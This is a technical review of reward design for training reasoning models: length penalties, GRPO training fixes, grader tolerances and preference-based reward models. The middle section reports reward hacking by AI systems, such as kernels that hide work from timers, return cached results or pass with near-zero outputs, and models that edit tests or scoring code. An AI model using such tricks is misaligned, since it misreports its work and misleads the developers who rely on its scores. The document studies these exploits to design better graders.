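The developers added their techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 30% on AIME 2024 with ordinary GRPO. Ignoring truncated answers in the updates raised the score to 36%. A change to GRPO's clipping rule then raised it to 38%, and the soft punishment raised it to 41%. Not penalising truncated answers at all therefore produced a bigger gain than the soft punishment. These figures come from a single sequence of additions, and the soft punishment might have contributed more or less if it had come first.

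*Magistral* uses the same ramp as *DAPO*, but its maximum penalty is 0.1 points instead of 1. Correctness is worth 0.9 points, so the full penalty is a ninth of the gap between a right and a wrong answer, compared with half in *DAPO*. Mistral's developers raised the penalty-free length from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000 so that answers could keep growing, and they found that the reward for correctness rose with the logarithm of length.

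### One formula for many length rewards

Liu, Zhou and colleagues write most length rewards for reasoning in a common form:

total reward = C(y) + λ(y) × S(y)

Here C is the reward for correctness, S is the reward for length, and λ determines when S counts. For example, if λ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, a wrong answer earns no reward for being short.

The table applies the formula to the paper's own method, LASER, and to five earlier ones: plain truncation, ThinkPrune, L1 (in two versions), and the length reward of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot. T is the target length, W is the reward for a wrong answer, and α and δ are constants.

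| Method | Correct answer of length L | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1 if L ≤ T, otherwise W | W |
| ThinkPrune | The same, with T changing between stages | W |
| LASER | 1.5 if L ≤ T, otherwise 1 | W |
| L1-Exact | 1 − α × abs(L − T) | W − α × abs(L − T) |
| L1-Max | α(T − L) + δ, kept between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.5 for the shortest in the group, falling linearly to 0.5 for the longest | W, falling to W − 0.5 for the longest |

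(The paper prints the two lengths in L1-Max the other way round, which would reward overlong answers.)

The Kimi reward compares each answer's length with the others in its group instead of with a fixed limit, so the pressure to be shorter never ends. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested a related method, Efficient Reasoning, which subtracts a sigmoid of relative length from the reward for correct answers. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 83.9% to between 74% and 78%, and early in training the total reward rose while accuracy fell. L1-Max trains on a range of length targets. Its reward rose steadily when the model could write up to 4,096 tokens but fluctuated when the maximum was 16,384.

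LASER also uses a threshold, but it is gentler than truncation. W is −0.5 in these experiments, so a correct answer that runs over the target loses 1.5 points under truncation but only misses a 0.5-point bonus under LASER. LASER's maximum length is also far above the target, so the model can usually finish its answer.

Suppose a model can answer briefly, with probability p of being right, or at length, with probability q. Under LASER, the brief answer earns 2p − 0.5 on average and the long one earns 1.5q − 0.5, so the long answer earns more if p is less than three quarters of q. Under truncation, the long answer always earns −0.5, so the brief one earns more on average if it has any chance of being right.

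The results fit this calculation. The table gives percentages of correct answers for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 28.9 | 56.9 | 10,177 |
| Truncation at 8,192 | 81.8 | 24.8 | 55.3 | 2,915 |
| LASER, target 2,048 | 83.6 | 29.2 | 57.1 | 2,895 |
| LASER, target 8,192 | 85.6 | 31.5 | 60.2 | 4,509 |
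| Truncation at 4,096 | 77.7 | 19.2 | 49.4 | 1,646 |
| L1-Max, target 4,096 | 79.7 | 20.0 | 51.4 | 1,245 |

At almost the same average length, LASER scored 1.8 points higher than truncation overall and 4.4 points higher on AIME. Both rewards jump at a fixed number of tokens, so the improvement must come from the size of the jump, the exemption for wrong answers and the room to finish an answer past the limit, not from a smoother curve. L1-Max, which uses a graded reward, also beat truncation at short lengths, with higher accuracy and fewer tokens than the 4,096-token cutoff.

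LASER does not enforce its target length. With a target of 2,048 tokens, its AIME answers still averaged 4,815 tokens. This may suit a developer who wants to cut inference costs, since difficult problems get more space, but it would not work for text that has to fit on a form.

The paper's final version of the method, LASER-D, sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems. About every 20 steps, it samples answers to a few hundred problems and sets each level's target to the shortest length that should allow at least one complete, correct answer among a problem's samples. LASER-D reached 60.3% average accuracy with 3,520 tokens. LASER with a target of 8,192 tokens reached the same accuracy but used about 1,000 more tokens.

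### Repairing the training instead of the penalty

*DLER* challenges the idea that truncation should be replaced by a penalty with a better shape. It argues that truncation has a bad reputation because developers paired it with unsuitable training. The main experiments applied the 4,000-token cutoff described earlier to two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The paper identifies three problems. First, shorter cutoffs make the advantages noisier, raising their average variance from 0.29 at 16,000 tokens to 0.40 at 4,000. Second, many groups give no signal, early in training because every answer fails and later because every answer succeeds. In that later stage, all 16 answers succeeded on almost 40% of prompts, mostly easy ones that pulled the model towards needlessly short answers. Third, the model's outputs become too uniform for it to discover new ways of reasoning.

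Batch normalisation addresses the noise, and dynamic sampling addresses the missing signal, as described earlier. The remedy for uniformity concerns clipping, the GRPO rule that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. This rule holds back rare tokens most. *DAPO* explains that, with the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the update stops reinforcing it, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted.

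In *DLER*, clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of them were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper clipping limit to 28% let training reinforce these words, and the outputs stayed varied.

With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405 on average, while its mean accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 69.7%. The smaller model's answers shrank from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 56.7%. On AIME 2024, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4%, whereas truncation under ordinary GRPO had reduced its score by a third.

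The authors then kept this training recipe and changed the penalty. They compared truncation with L1-Max, LASER's step bonus, and a cosine-shaped penalty, all with a target of 4,000 tokens. They plotted each model's accuracy against its average length on three benchmarks. The frontier consists of the models that no other beats on both measures.

Models trained with the new recipe made up the entire frontier of accuracy and length on every benchmark. For example, the step bonus gave higher accuracy than two published LASER models at a similar or shorter length. But changing the penalty only moved a model along the frontier, to somewhat longer and more accurate answers or shorter and less accurate ones. Truncation matched or beat the more complicated penalties, and training with it took less compute because generation stopped at the cutoff.

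The comparison covers one model and one target length, and the recipe was designed around truncation. Dynamic sampling, for example, helps most when many groups have identical rewards, which is less common under a graded penalty. A recipe tuned for L1-Max might have improved that penalty's results more.

The plots also give little evidence about strict compliance, because they show average length, not the share of answers over 4,000 tokens, and the models could write up to 32,000 tokens in testing. The truncation-trained 7B model averaged 3,230 tokens on AIME 2024. Every answer could have stayed within the limit, but the average would be the same if 90% of answers averaged 2,500 tokens and the other 10% averaged 9,800. In a separate test that stopped every answer at 4,000 or 5,000 tokens, the truncation-trained models got more answers right than earlier published models. That test did not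 compare the different penalties under the new recipe.

This also helps reconcile *DLER* with the experiment on summaries. Fujikoshi and Okadome trained with a threshold using ordinary GRPO, without *DLER*'s repairs, and sampled four outputs per prompt, a quarter as many as *DLER*. They also counted every violation, while *DLER* reported average token counts. A threshold can work well enough for shortening reasoning when training supplies enough mixed groups, but still work poorly for teaching a small model to write about 80 words.

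The recipe did not always preserve accuracy. When Liu, Dong and colleagues applied it to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, with a cutoff of 6,000 tokens, answers became 55% shorter but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to the public training problems, which were too easy for that model. They restored the accuracy by scaling down the largest quarter of the weight changes and adding only those to the original model, though this made answers somewhat longer.

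### Later tests of the same claim

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the training further. It keeps the truncation reward, which is 1 for a correct answer within the limit and 0 for anything else, but drops the KL term and GRPO's normalisation. Wrong or overlong answers then contribute nothing to the update, so the method becomes ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct, short answers.

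The table compares this method with published alternatives on five mathematics benchmarks, using the same two sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model.

| Method | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.0 | 10,178 | 73.3 | 8,199 |
| ThinkPrune | 56.8 | 2,806 | 69.7 | 4,188 |
| L1 | 57.8 | 2,268 | 67.3 | 2,356 |
| LASER | 59.8 | 4,909 | 72.8 | 3,660 |
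| Truncation with simplified training | 59.9 | 2,186 | 72.8 | 2,454 |

ThinkPrune also uses truncation, yet its answers are longer and less accurate at both model sizes. That supports the claim that training matters more than shape, although ThinkPrune also changes its limit in stages. LASER's step bonus matches the simplified method's accuracy on the 7B model and nearly matches it on the smaller one, but uses many more tokens. Zhao and colleagues compare complete methods and do not try a graded penalty within their own training. Their results therefore show that a plain cutoff can work very well, but do not rule out that a different shape would improve on it.

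*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that models trained with a short maximum length may come to prefer shorter outputs whatever the length reward. Reasoning also tends to lengthen and then shorten during training. If a comparison changes the maximum length or the number of training steps along with the penalty, a reduction attributed to the penalty might therefore have happened anyway. This could affect the comparison of truncation and LASER above, because truncation lowers the maximum length by definition.

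### How strong, and for which answers?

The size of a penalty matters whatever its shape. *DARTS* (2026), a method for speeding up training, keeps the length penalty from earlier work. A larger penalty lowered performance on other tasks by 2 to 7%, so *DARTS* instead changes which answers GRPO compares, filling most of each group with the shortest samples and adding one of the longest. A long correct answer can still earn a high advantage this way.

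A length penalty can also take more from a good answer than from a poor one of the same length. GR³, the method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the answer's length relative to the group average, whereas the methods above add or subtract points. If the factor is 0.8, an answer worth 1 point loses 0.2 and one worth 0.1 loses 0.02. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses GR³ as a comparison for open-ended tasks, where a reward model supplies the quality score.

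Other developers weaken the penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a ramp like the one in *DAPO*, but for correct answers it multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that solve the problem. A correct answer to a problem solved in a quarter of attempts gets a quarter of the penalty. Wrong answers get the full penalty. So does any answer that reaches the maximum length without finishing, so the model can't avoid the penalty by running to the limit.

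The Adaptive Length Penalty described in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also scales with the solve rate, but it penalizes every token, starting with the first. In groups of eight, the penalty per token is eight times as large for a problem the model always solves as for one it solves once.

*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) criticises fixed length targets because they often don't transfer between datasets, and because the resulting penalty changes in strength as answers get shorter during training. It instead gives each question its own target, updates that target during training, and applies the penalty only when the model is doing better on that question than it has in the past. The length term cannot fall below −0.9, a floor meant to keep a correct answer from scoring less than a wrong one.

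A length penalty can also be divided unevenly among the parts of an answer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies no penalty up to an adaptive target, then calculates one penalty for the excess and divides it among the reasoning steps. Each step's share is proportional to e^(−g/τ), where g is how much the step raised the log-probability the method uses to measure progress and τ controls how uneven the division is. With two steps and τ = 1, a step that adds nothing to the log-probability gets 73% of the penalty, and one that adds 1 unit gets 27%. The aim is to cut length mainly from the less useful steps.

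## How do optimisers exploit the boundary a grader draws?

An optimiser is anything that searches for high-scoring outputs, such as a training algorithm, a program that evolves candidate solutions, or a rule that picks the best of several finished answers. It can exploit a grader's boundary in several ways. If a grading program limits summaries to 100 words, a model might write exactly 100 words every time, which is called cap-hugging. It might join words with hyphens, because the program counts anything between two spaces as one word, and so exceed the intended limit while staying within the measured one. It might also move surplus text into a footnote that the program doesn't count, so the summary is still too long but passes the check. If the grader gives a little credit for each topic mentioned, the model might collect many small credits by listing topics instead of explaining them.

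Of these exploits, only cap-hugging obeys the rule. It does no harm if the grader measures the right quantity exactly, but leaves no room for error if the measurement is uncertain.

### Why the best choice sits on the cap

*Safety Game* proves that an optimiser given a hard cap on average extra risk will normally take on as much risk as the cap allows. For each prompt, its method takes a set of finished answers, including a safe refusal, and estimates how much more helpful and how much riskier each answer is than the refusal. It then sets the probability of giving each answer to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average extra risk at or below the cap. The method does not train a model.

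Suppose answer A adds 1 unit of helpfulness and 1 unit of risk compared with refusing, and the cap on average risk is 0.25. The best plan gives A 25% of the time and refuses otherwise, so the average risk is exactly 0.25. A plan that gave A only 20% of the time would stay 0.05 units below the cap, but it would also be 0.05 units less helpful on average.

The paper's first proposition generalises this. If the most helpful plan would exceed the cap, every best plan within the cap has an average risk equal to the cap. The paper's proof shifts a little probability from the refusal to a riskier, more helpful answer. That step fails if the plan never refuses, but the result still holds, because shifting a little probability towards the best uncapped plan works in every case.

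According to the second proposition, when two plans at the cap are almost equally helpful, tiny changes in the scores or the cap can change which one ranks higher or push the previous best plan over the cap. Suppose answer B adds 0.505 units of helpfulness and 0.5 units of risk. Giving B half the time yields 0.2525 units of helpfulness, slightly more than the 0.25 from giving A a quarter of the time. If the scorer overrates A's helpfulness by 0.02, A's plan appears to yield 0.255 and ranks higher.

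These flips reduce estimated helpfulness very little, so they matter mainly when the answers differ in ways the scores don't measure. A small change to the cap alone has even less effect. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.249 reduces B's share only from 50% to 49.8%.

To discourage plans that take risk right up to the cap, the paper replaces the hard cap with a sigmoid penalty, β / (1 + e^(−κ(R − T))), where R is the average extra risk and T is the cap. With the experiments' settings of β = 10 and κ = 30, and only answer A available, the best plan gives A about 6% of the time, compared with 25% under the hard cap. The sigmoid leaves a safety margin but loses about three quarters of the helpfulness the cap allows.

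The paper compares the sigmoid with a "linear" penalty, which is a hinge because it is zero up to the cap. The table shows scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Model | Without the method | Sigmoid | Hinge | Refusals with the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.20 | 43.66 | 51.36 | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.70 | 50.00 | 50.40 | 16.8% |

The hinge did much better than the sigmoid on the smaller model, but on the larger one it led by only one question in 250. It also fell back on the refusal for many questions, while the sigmoid never did, so part of the hinge's lead may come from refusing rather than from choosing better answers. The labels are also in some doubt, because the main results table attributes the smaller model's score of 51.4 to the sigmoid. On another benchmark, a reward model rated the sigmoid's choices slightly higher.

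These results are about choosing among finished answers. Training also changes which answers the model writes, so the comparison does not show which penalty would train a better model.

Staying just inside a grader's limit can also be legitimate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs that search for mathematical objects. One of the 67 problems was to stack blocks so that they overhang a table as far as possible without toppling. The stack's centre of mass must stay behind the table's edge, which limits five blocks to an overhang of just under 1.142 block widths. The scoring code rejected any stack whose centre of mass came within a tiny tolerance of the edge. AlphaEvolve's program placed the centre of mass at exactly twice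 that tolerance from the edge, so the stack was valid and its overhang was almost as large as possible.

### When the measured limit differs from the intended one

Tolerances caused more trouble on other problems. In the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao, who worked on the project, describes using AlphaEvolve to search for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first scoring code treated distances as equal if they differed by less than a small tolerance. AlphaEvolve placed many corners in almost the same spot, so the differences between the distances fell within that tolerance.

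Georgiev and colleagues then scaled each polygon to a fixed size and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. For the same error in the distances, making the shortest side ten times shorter multiplies the result by 100. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three other corners at the same distance from it, but none in which every corner has four.

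Similar cases are common among GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors, because developers reward speed and usually check correctness only up to a tolerance. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) examined KernelBench, a standard benchmark, in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* At the 16-bit precision they used, KernelBench accepts outputs within about 0.01 of the correct values. On 4 of the 60 problems they checked, the correct values are so small that a kernel returning only zeros passes.

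In one of these problems, a kernel must output rows of 393,216 probabilities, which average about 0.0000025 each. A kernel that wrote only 0.3% of the output passed, with a measured speedup of 283 times. Another kernel calculated the probabilities separately for each block of 1,024, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. For two days, the researchers thought this kernel was their best result. They now require the total error to be below 2% of the output's size, which rules out both kernels.

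Both kernels came from ordinary sampling, without any training against the benchmark. Training with this score as the reward would make such kernels more common.

A relative tolerance has the opposite weakness. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits programs that grade mathematical answers, including one that allows an error of 0.01%. This program rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall acceptance rate for off-by-one answers, 16%, does not show this sudden switch.

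Similar exploits have appeared during training. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write GPU kernels. Some of the model's kernels stored an earlier result and returned it for new inputs. The result was wrong, but in a few cases the error was small enough to pass.

A model can also exploit a rule about the form of an answer. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six exploits, including a custom kernel that only copies its input and another whose result the program ignores. In both cases, the answer contains the required custom kernel, but the standard library still performs the computation. In *Kevin* (2025), another model trained to write GPU kernels combined the operations that needed little compute and left the more demanding ones to the library. Its developers then gave no reward to any answer that used the library's operations.

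*Kevin* also explains why weak models are especially likely to learn such tricks. If all genuine attempts fail, a copied solution may be the only output that earns a reward, and normalisation then reinforces it as strongly as it would a lone genuine solution. This is why *Kevin* switched to a stronger starting model.

Optimisers can also exploit the mistakes of a judging model that has a pass mark. In one test, *Safety Game* used Llama-Guard, which estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe, to judge answers to 440 unsafe requests, with 16 human-labelled answers each. About 18% of the answers that passed were unsafe, but a simple rule that picked the most helpful passing answer for each request chose an unsafe one 35% of the time. Selecting for helpfulness thus roughly doubled the share of unsafe answers. The paper also reports an expected unsafe rate of 18.0% for this rule, which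 is consistent with the 35% figure only if that rate averages over several passing answers.

### Moving the violation out of view

A grader that checks a limit only at certain points can miss violations between them. One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to find the largest sofa that can turn a corner in a corridor. If the scoring code checked the sofa's position only at certain moments, the sofa could cut through the wall between checks. Tao explains that the team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the move.

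An optimiser can exploit both the correctness check and the timer in a GPU benchmark. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) report flagging 14.5% of an AI agent's submissions to an NVIDIA benchmark for gaming the score. A GPU can run several queues of work, called streams, and some kernels did their calculations in a stream that the timer did not measure. Others calculated the answer during the correctness check, stored it and returned the stored copy during timing. One kernel gave correct results on its first run and did no work in the timed runs.

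*CUDA-L1* also reports hidden streams and stored results during training. Changing the penalty's shape would not discourage these exploits, because a threshold, a hinge and a quadratic all deduct nothing when the grader measures no violation.

Optimisers also exploit incomplete tests. In *Omokage* (2026), a study of AI agents that write GPU kernels, one task was to find the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network. The random test networks had so many zero-length connections that every correct distance was zero. Four models exploited this and exceeded the benchmark's speed bound by factors of 24 to 78. On another task, five models replaced the requested method for solving equations with one that works well on the test data but slows down or fails on other inputs.

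The researchers replaced the random networks with measured internet delays and used more general equations. When they reran the agents, only one solution to these two tasks exceeded the bound, and it did so by using reduced precision.

Passing the tests still did not guarantee correct code. The researchers collected 77 reports of possible bugs in 67 solutions that had passed, and reproduced 56 on permitted inputs that the tests had not covered. Some solutions gave wrong results, while others crashed or never finished. Many of these bugs may be ordinary mistakes rather than exploits, but a reward based on the same tests would not penalise them.

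Models with access to the grader's files sometimes change the grader. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes models that raised their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for several versions of one prompt. Models cheated in 80% of attempts with the original wording, 70% when the prompt told them not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked them to use only methods the designer probably intended.

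Rogero also quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI model during training. The model had worked out that some tests supplied an empty input and checked only what the program returned, so it planned to report success immediately whenever the input was empty. Rogero also cites a review by the coding company Cursor, which had a model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at software problems. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A pass/fail test rewards both kinds of success equally.

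### Many small credits

Graded rewards can encourage a model to collect small gains instead of completing the task. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model trained to name emotions in its own words and rewarded when those words match reference labels. Because the score ignored synonyms, adding another word did not lower it and might produce a match. The model began to produce long lists of emotions, so the developers multiplied the score by a factor that penalises them.

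Rewards for length can produce padding too. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model trained with a reward that varies with length along a cosine curve. On hard questions, the model lengthened its reasoning by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. Adding a penalty for repeated phrases improved the model's results and shortened its reasoning. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole answer.

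*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that an exact target length encourages the same behaviour, since a model can fill the remaining space with repetition. It argues for a one-sided limit that discourages unnecessary reasoning without separately rewarding brevity. A threshold penalty or a hinge penalty on the excess length fits this description, and neither rewards a model for padding an answer that is already short enough.

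Graded scores are still valuable for guiding a search. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to arrange seven infinite cylinders of equal radius so that each touches all the others. A score based on the distances between the cylinders gave faster and better results than counting the touching pairs. The total squared error fell to about 10^(−23) within two hours, but with eight cylinders it never fell below 0.003. AlphaEvolve could exploit rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the researchers also required all contacts to lie within a cube of limited size.

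Economists have compared cut-offs and graded pay in a similar way. In the 1970s, James Mirrlees showed in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* that an employer who sees only noisy results can do almost as well as one who observes effort. The employer pays a fixed wage but imposes a very harsh penalty for results so poor that a diligent worker would almost never produce them. Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, explain that this can fail if workers see their results accumulate, because anyone safely above the cut-off can stop trying. In their model, the best pay rises linearly with total output, so the next unit is worth the same whatever came before. The Pakistani taxpayers studied by Kleven and Waseem also responded to cut-offs, clustering just below the incomes at which their tax bills jumped. Linear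 pay removes the reason to aim for a cut-off, but it doesn't stop anyone from inflating the measured result.

### Safety margins and hidden limits

A developer can train with a stricter limit than the one that applies in use. How much this helps depends on the penalty's shape. Suppose each extra word earns 0.01 points, as in the earlier examples. Training can change the model's average summary length, but individual summaries vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 words. The table shows the best average length and the share of summaries that exceed the real limit of 100 words.

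| Limit in training | Threshold, 1 point | Hinge, 0.02 a word |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 93 words, 1% over | 100 words, 50% over |
| 95 words | 88 words, under 0.1% over | 95 words, 5% over |
| Hidden, between 80 and 120 words | 79 words, under 0.1% over | 100 words, 50% over |

The threshold penalty deducts a full point for exceeding the limit by one word, so the best average length is already 7 words below the limit. The hinge penalty deducts very little for a small excess, and the best average stays at the training limit, as it did earlier with a noisy grader. A stricter training limit is therefore much more useful with the hinge, while with the threshold it mostly makes summaries shorter than necessary.

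A stricter limit can also offset the overshoot from a quadratic penalty, but the right margin differs between prompts because the overshoot depends on how much reward each word adds. A stricter limit does not fix a threshold penalty that is too small. If the lengths did not vary, lowering the limit from 100 words to 95 would raise the penalty needed to keep the highest-scoring summary at the limit, instead of at 160 words, from just over 0.60 points to just over 0.65.

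Trained models do not always find the best margin. Fujikoshi and Okadome's exponential reward left one model's summaries slightly too long on average, although shorter ones would have earned a higher reward. A stricter limit may therefore be useful even when the calculation suggests the model should leave a margin on its own.

*Safety Game* shows that if every risk score is within ε of the true risk, lowering the cap by 2ε guarantees that the true average risk stays within the original cap. The margin is 2ε because the method compares each answer's score with the refusal's, and both may be wrong by up to ε. In the example with a cap of 0.25, errors of up to 0.05 would require a cap of 0.15, so answer A's share would fall from 25% to 15%. A few errors larger than ε could still push the true average risk above the original cap.

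In the paper's experiments with Llama-Guard as the scorer, tightening the cap from −2 to −5 on the method's risk scale cut the expected rate of unsafe answers from 15.5% to 1.1%. The average quality of the refusals, which another model rated from 1 to 3, fell only from 2.11 to 2.01.

Another possible defence is to draw the limit at random and hide it from the model. With a threshold penalty and a hidden limit between 80 and 120 words, each extra word in that range raises the chance of a penalty by 2.5 percentage points. The average penalty therefore rises gradually, which gives the algorithm something to learn from even when every summary is slightly over 100 words. Using the same random limit for all outputs in a group ensures that none does best just because it drew a higher limit. But as the table shows, the length with the best average reward falls to 79 words, so the model now stays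 just under the lowest possible limit.

Hiding the limit helps little with the hinge penalty, because that penalty already has a slope. With a weaker hinge of 0.011 points per word, hiding the limit even raises the best average length from 104 words to 116.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) trains a reasoning model on prompts that each state a target length, such as 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens, and penalises responses in proportion to their distance from that target. This teaches the model to follow different length instructions, but it does not discourage the model from producing exactly the stated number of tokens.

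### More graders and better measures

Different graders can catch different exploits. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tests kernels on four hidden kinds of input, then has two language models inspect the code of the winning kernels. The code can reveal a trick that the outputs don't show.

The benefit of a second grader depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 10% of exploits, only 1% get past both. If both use the same loose tolerance, the second adds nothing. Extra graders also protect a pass/fail reward that requires every grader's approval better than one that averages their verdicts. An exploit that fools one of two graders earns nothing if both must pass the output, but half the reward if their verdicts are averaged.

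Requiring every grader to agree also rejects more good work. Two independent graders that each reject 5% of correct outputs will together reject almost 10%. Such errors can be common. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, found 28 defects in its own graders, of which 24 made them reject correct work and 2 let incorrect work pass. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

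A better measure helps every penalty shape because it reduces the gap between the measured violation and the real one. Shrinking a numerical tolerance may not be enough, as *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) shows for a program that checks formulas about cause and effect. In one family of wrong formulas, the error is (1/2)^(r+1), where r is a whole number that identifies the formula. With a tolerance of one in a million, the program accepts every formula in the family with r of 19 or more. A smaller tolerance raises that cutoff, but eventually the computer's rounding hides the error. For some of these problems, the paper instead uses exact arithmetic on random whole numbers, so it can calculate an upper bound on the chance of accepting a wrong formula.

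A strict pass/fail check can also come after a search guided by approximate, graded scores. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a bound on how quickly computers can multiply large matrices. To confirm the result, the researchers rounded the solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. Where they had to approximate a logarithm, they rounded it in the direction that could not make the result look better than it was.

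Exact agreement is often too strict for GPU kernels, because harmless rounding differences are normal. For most kernels, Lin and colleagues run a trusted version repeatedly on random inputs to find the tolerance it needs, then add a 25% safety margin. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead places each kernel inside the full AI model that will use it and measures that model's accuracy. Small numerical differences are acceptable if the model still works, but a kernel that returns an old result for a new input quickly causes errors that lower the model's accuracy.

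## Can a sharp limit be learned from preference comparisons?

A program that counts words can apply a sharp limit directly, but a reward model trained on comparisons has to infer the limit from judgments that one output is better than another.

The preference formula introduced earlier, σ(r_A − r_B), is known as the Bradley-Terry formula. To fit the scores r, training minimises the average over all pairs of

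loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes training a reward model on preference comparisons as logistic regression on differences in score. If both outputs have the same score, the loss is 0.69 and training pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.5. Once the preferred output is 2 points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13 and the strength to 0.12. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that this push is strongest for pairs with similar scores and vanishes as the reward model becomes confident.

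Preference comparisons depend only on the differences between scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that the zero can vary from prompt to prompt without changing any preference. If two summaries score 3 and 1, both may comply with the word limit, both may break it, or only the first may comply. Capping or bending the finished score cannot reveal which of these is true.

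### Three summaries around the limit

Suppose four summaries of 97, 99, 101 and 103 words are equally good apart from length, and the limit is 100 words. The table shows how often the shorter of two summaries should win under three scores. The first score drops by 2 points at the limit, the second falls by 2 points for each word over it, and the third falls by 1 point for every word.

| Comparison | Jump at the limit | Hinge from the limit | Shorter is always better |
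|---|---|---|---|
| 97 or 99 words | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 99 or 101 words | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 101 or 103 words | 50% | 98% | 88% |
| 99 or 103 words | 88% | 99.8% | 98% |

The comparison across the limit gives the same result under all three scores. To learn a jump, the reward model also needs pairs on the same side of the limit, and people must choose the shorter summary in about half of them. Even then, the jump could lie anywhere between 99 and 101 words. To place it just after 100, the model needs comparisons of 99 with 100 words, which should split evenly, and of 100 with 101 words, where people should favor the shorter summary.

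Real datasets seldom contain such evidence. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that they typically include only one comparison of any two answers, so they don't show how often each would win. An even split can appear only across many similar pairs. If labellers must pick a winner and always choose a 101-word answer over a 103-word one, the reward model learns a gradual penalty instead of a sharp limit.

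Where comparisons are missing, the result depends on how the reward model generalises. Suppose a very simple model's score changes by the same amount with each word. If it is trained only on pairs of 80-word and 130-word summaries, and the shorter one wins 88% of the time, it learns a penalty of 0.04 points a word. It then predicts that a 99-word summary beats a 101-word one only 52% of the time. If it is trained only on pairs of 99-word and 101-word summaries with the same win rate, it learns a penalty of 1 point a word and scores a 60-word summary 39 points above a 99-word one. A neural network can represent a sudden jump in the score, but neither set of pairs particularly favours learning one.

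The learned shape also depends on how reliably people notice a violation. Labellers who count words would reject a 101-word response as consistently as a 160-word one, which would produce a threshold penalty. Labellers who judge by eye might prefer a 99-word response to a 101-word one in 52% of cases and to a 160-word one in 95%. The fitted penalties would then be about 0.08 and 2.9 points, so the reward model would learn a graded penalty even though the instruction gave a strict limit.

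### Consistency is not importance

The formula estimates the size of a difference from how consistently people choose one side. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would almost always reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the formula assigns the two equal importance. A developer who wants to penalize the second violation far more needs another source of information about its severity.

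Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. Labelling took roughly 6 to 10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with a 56% smaller squared error than a model trained only on which answer won. The amounts carry extra information, although the first model also had the advantage of training on the quantity being tested.

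Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can lead to a model far worse than the best one available. When people make no errors, the better answer always wins, so the comparisons don't record how much better it is. Numerical rewards avoid this limitation, even when they are noisy.

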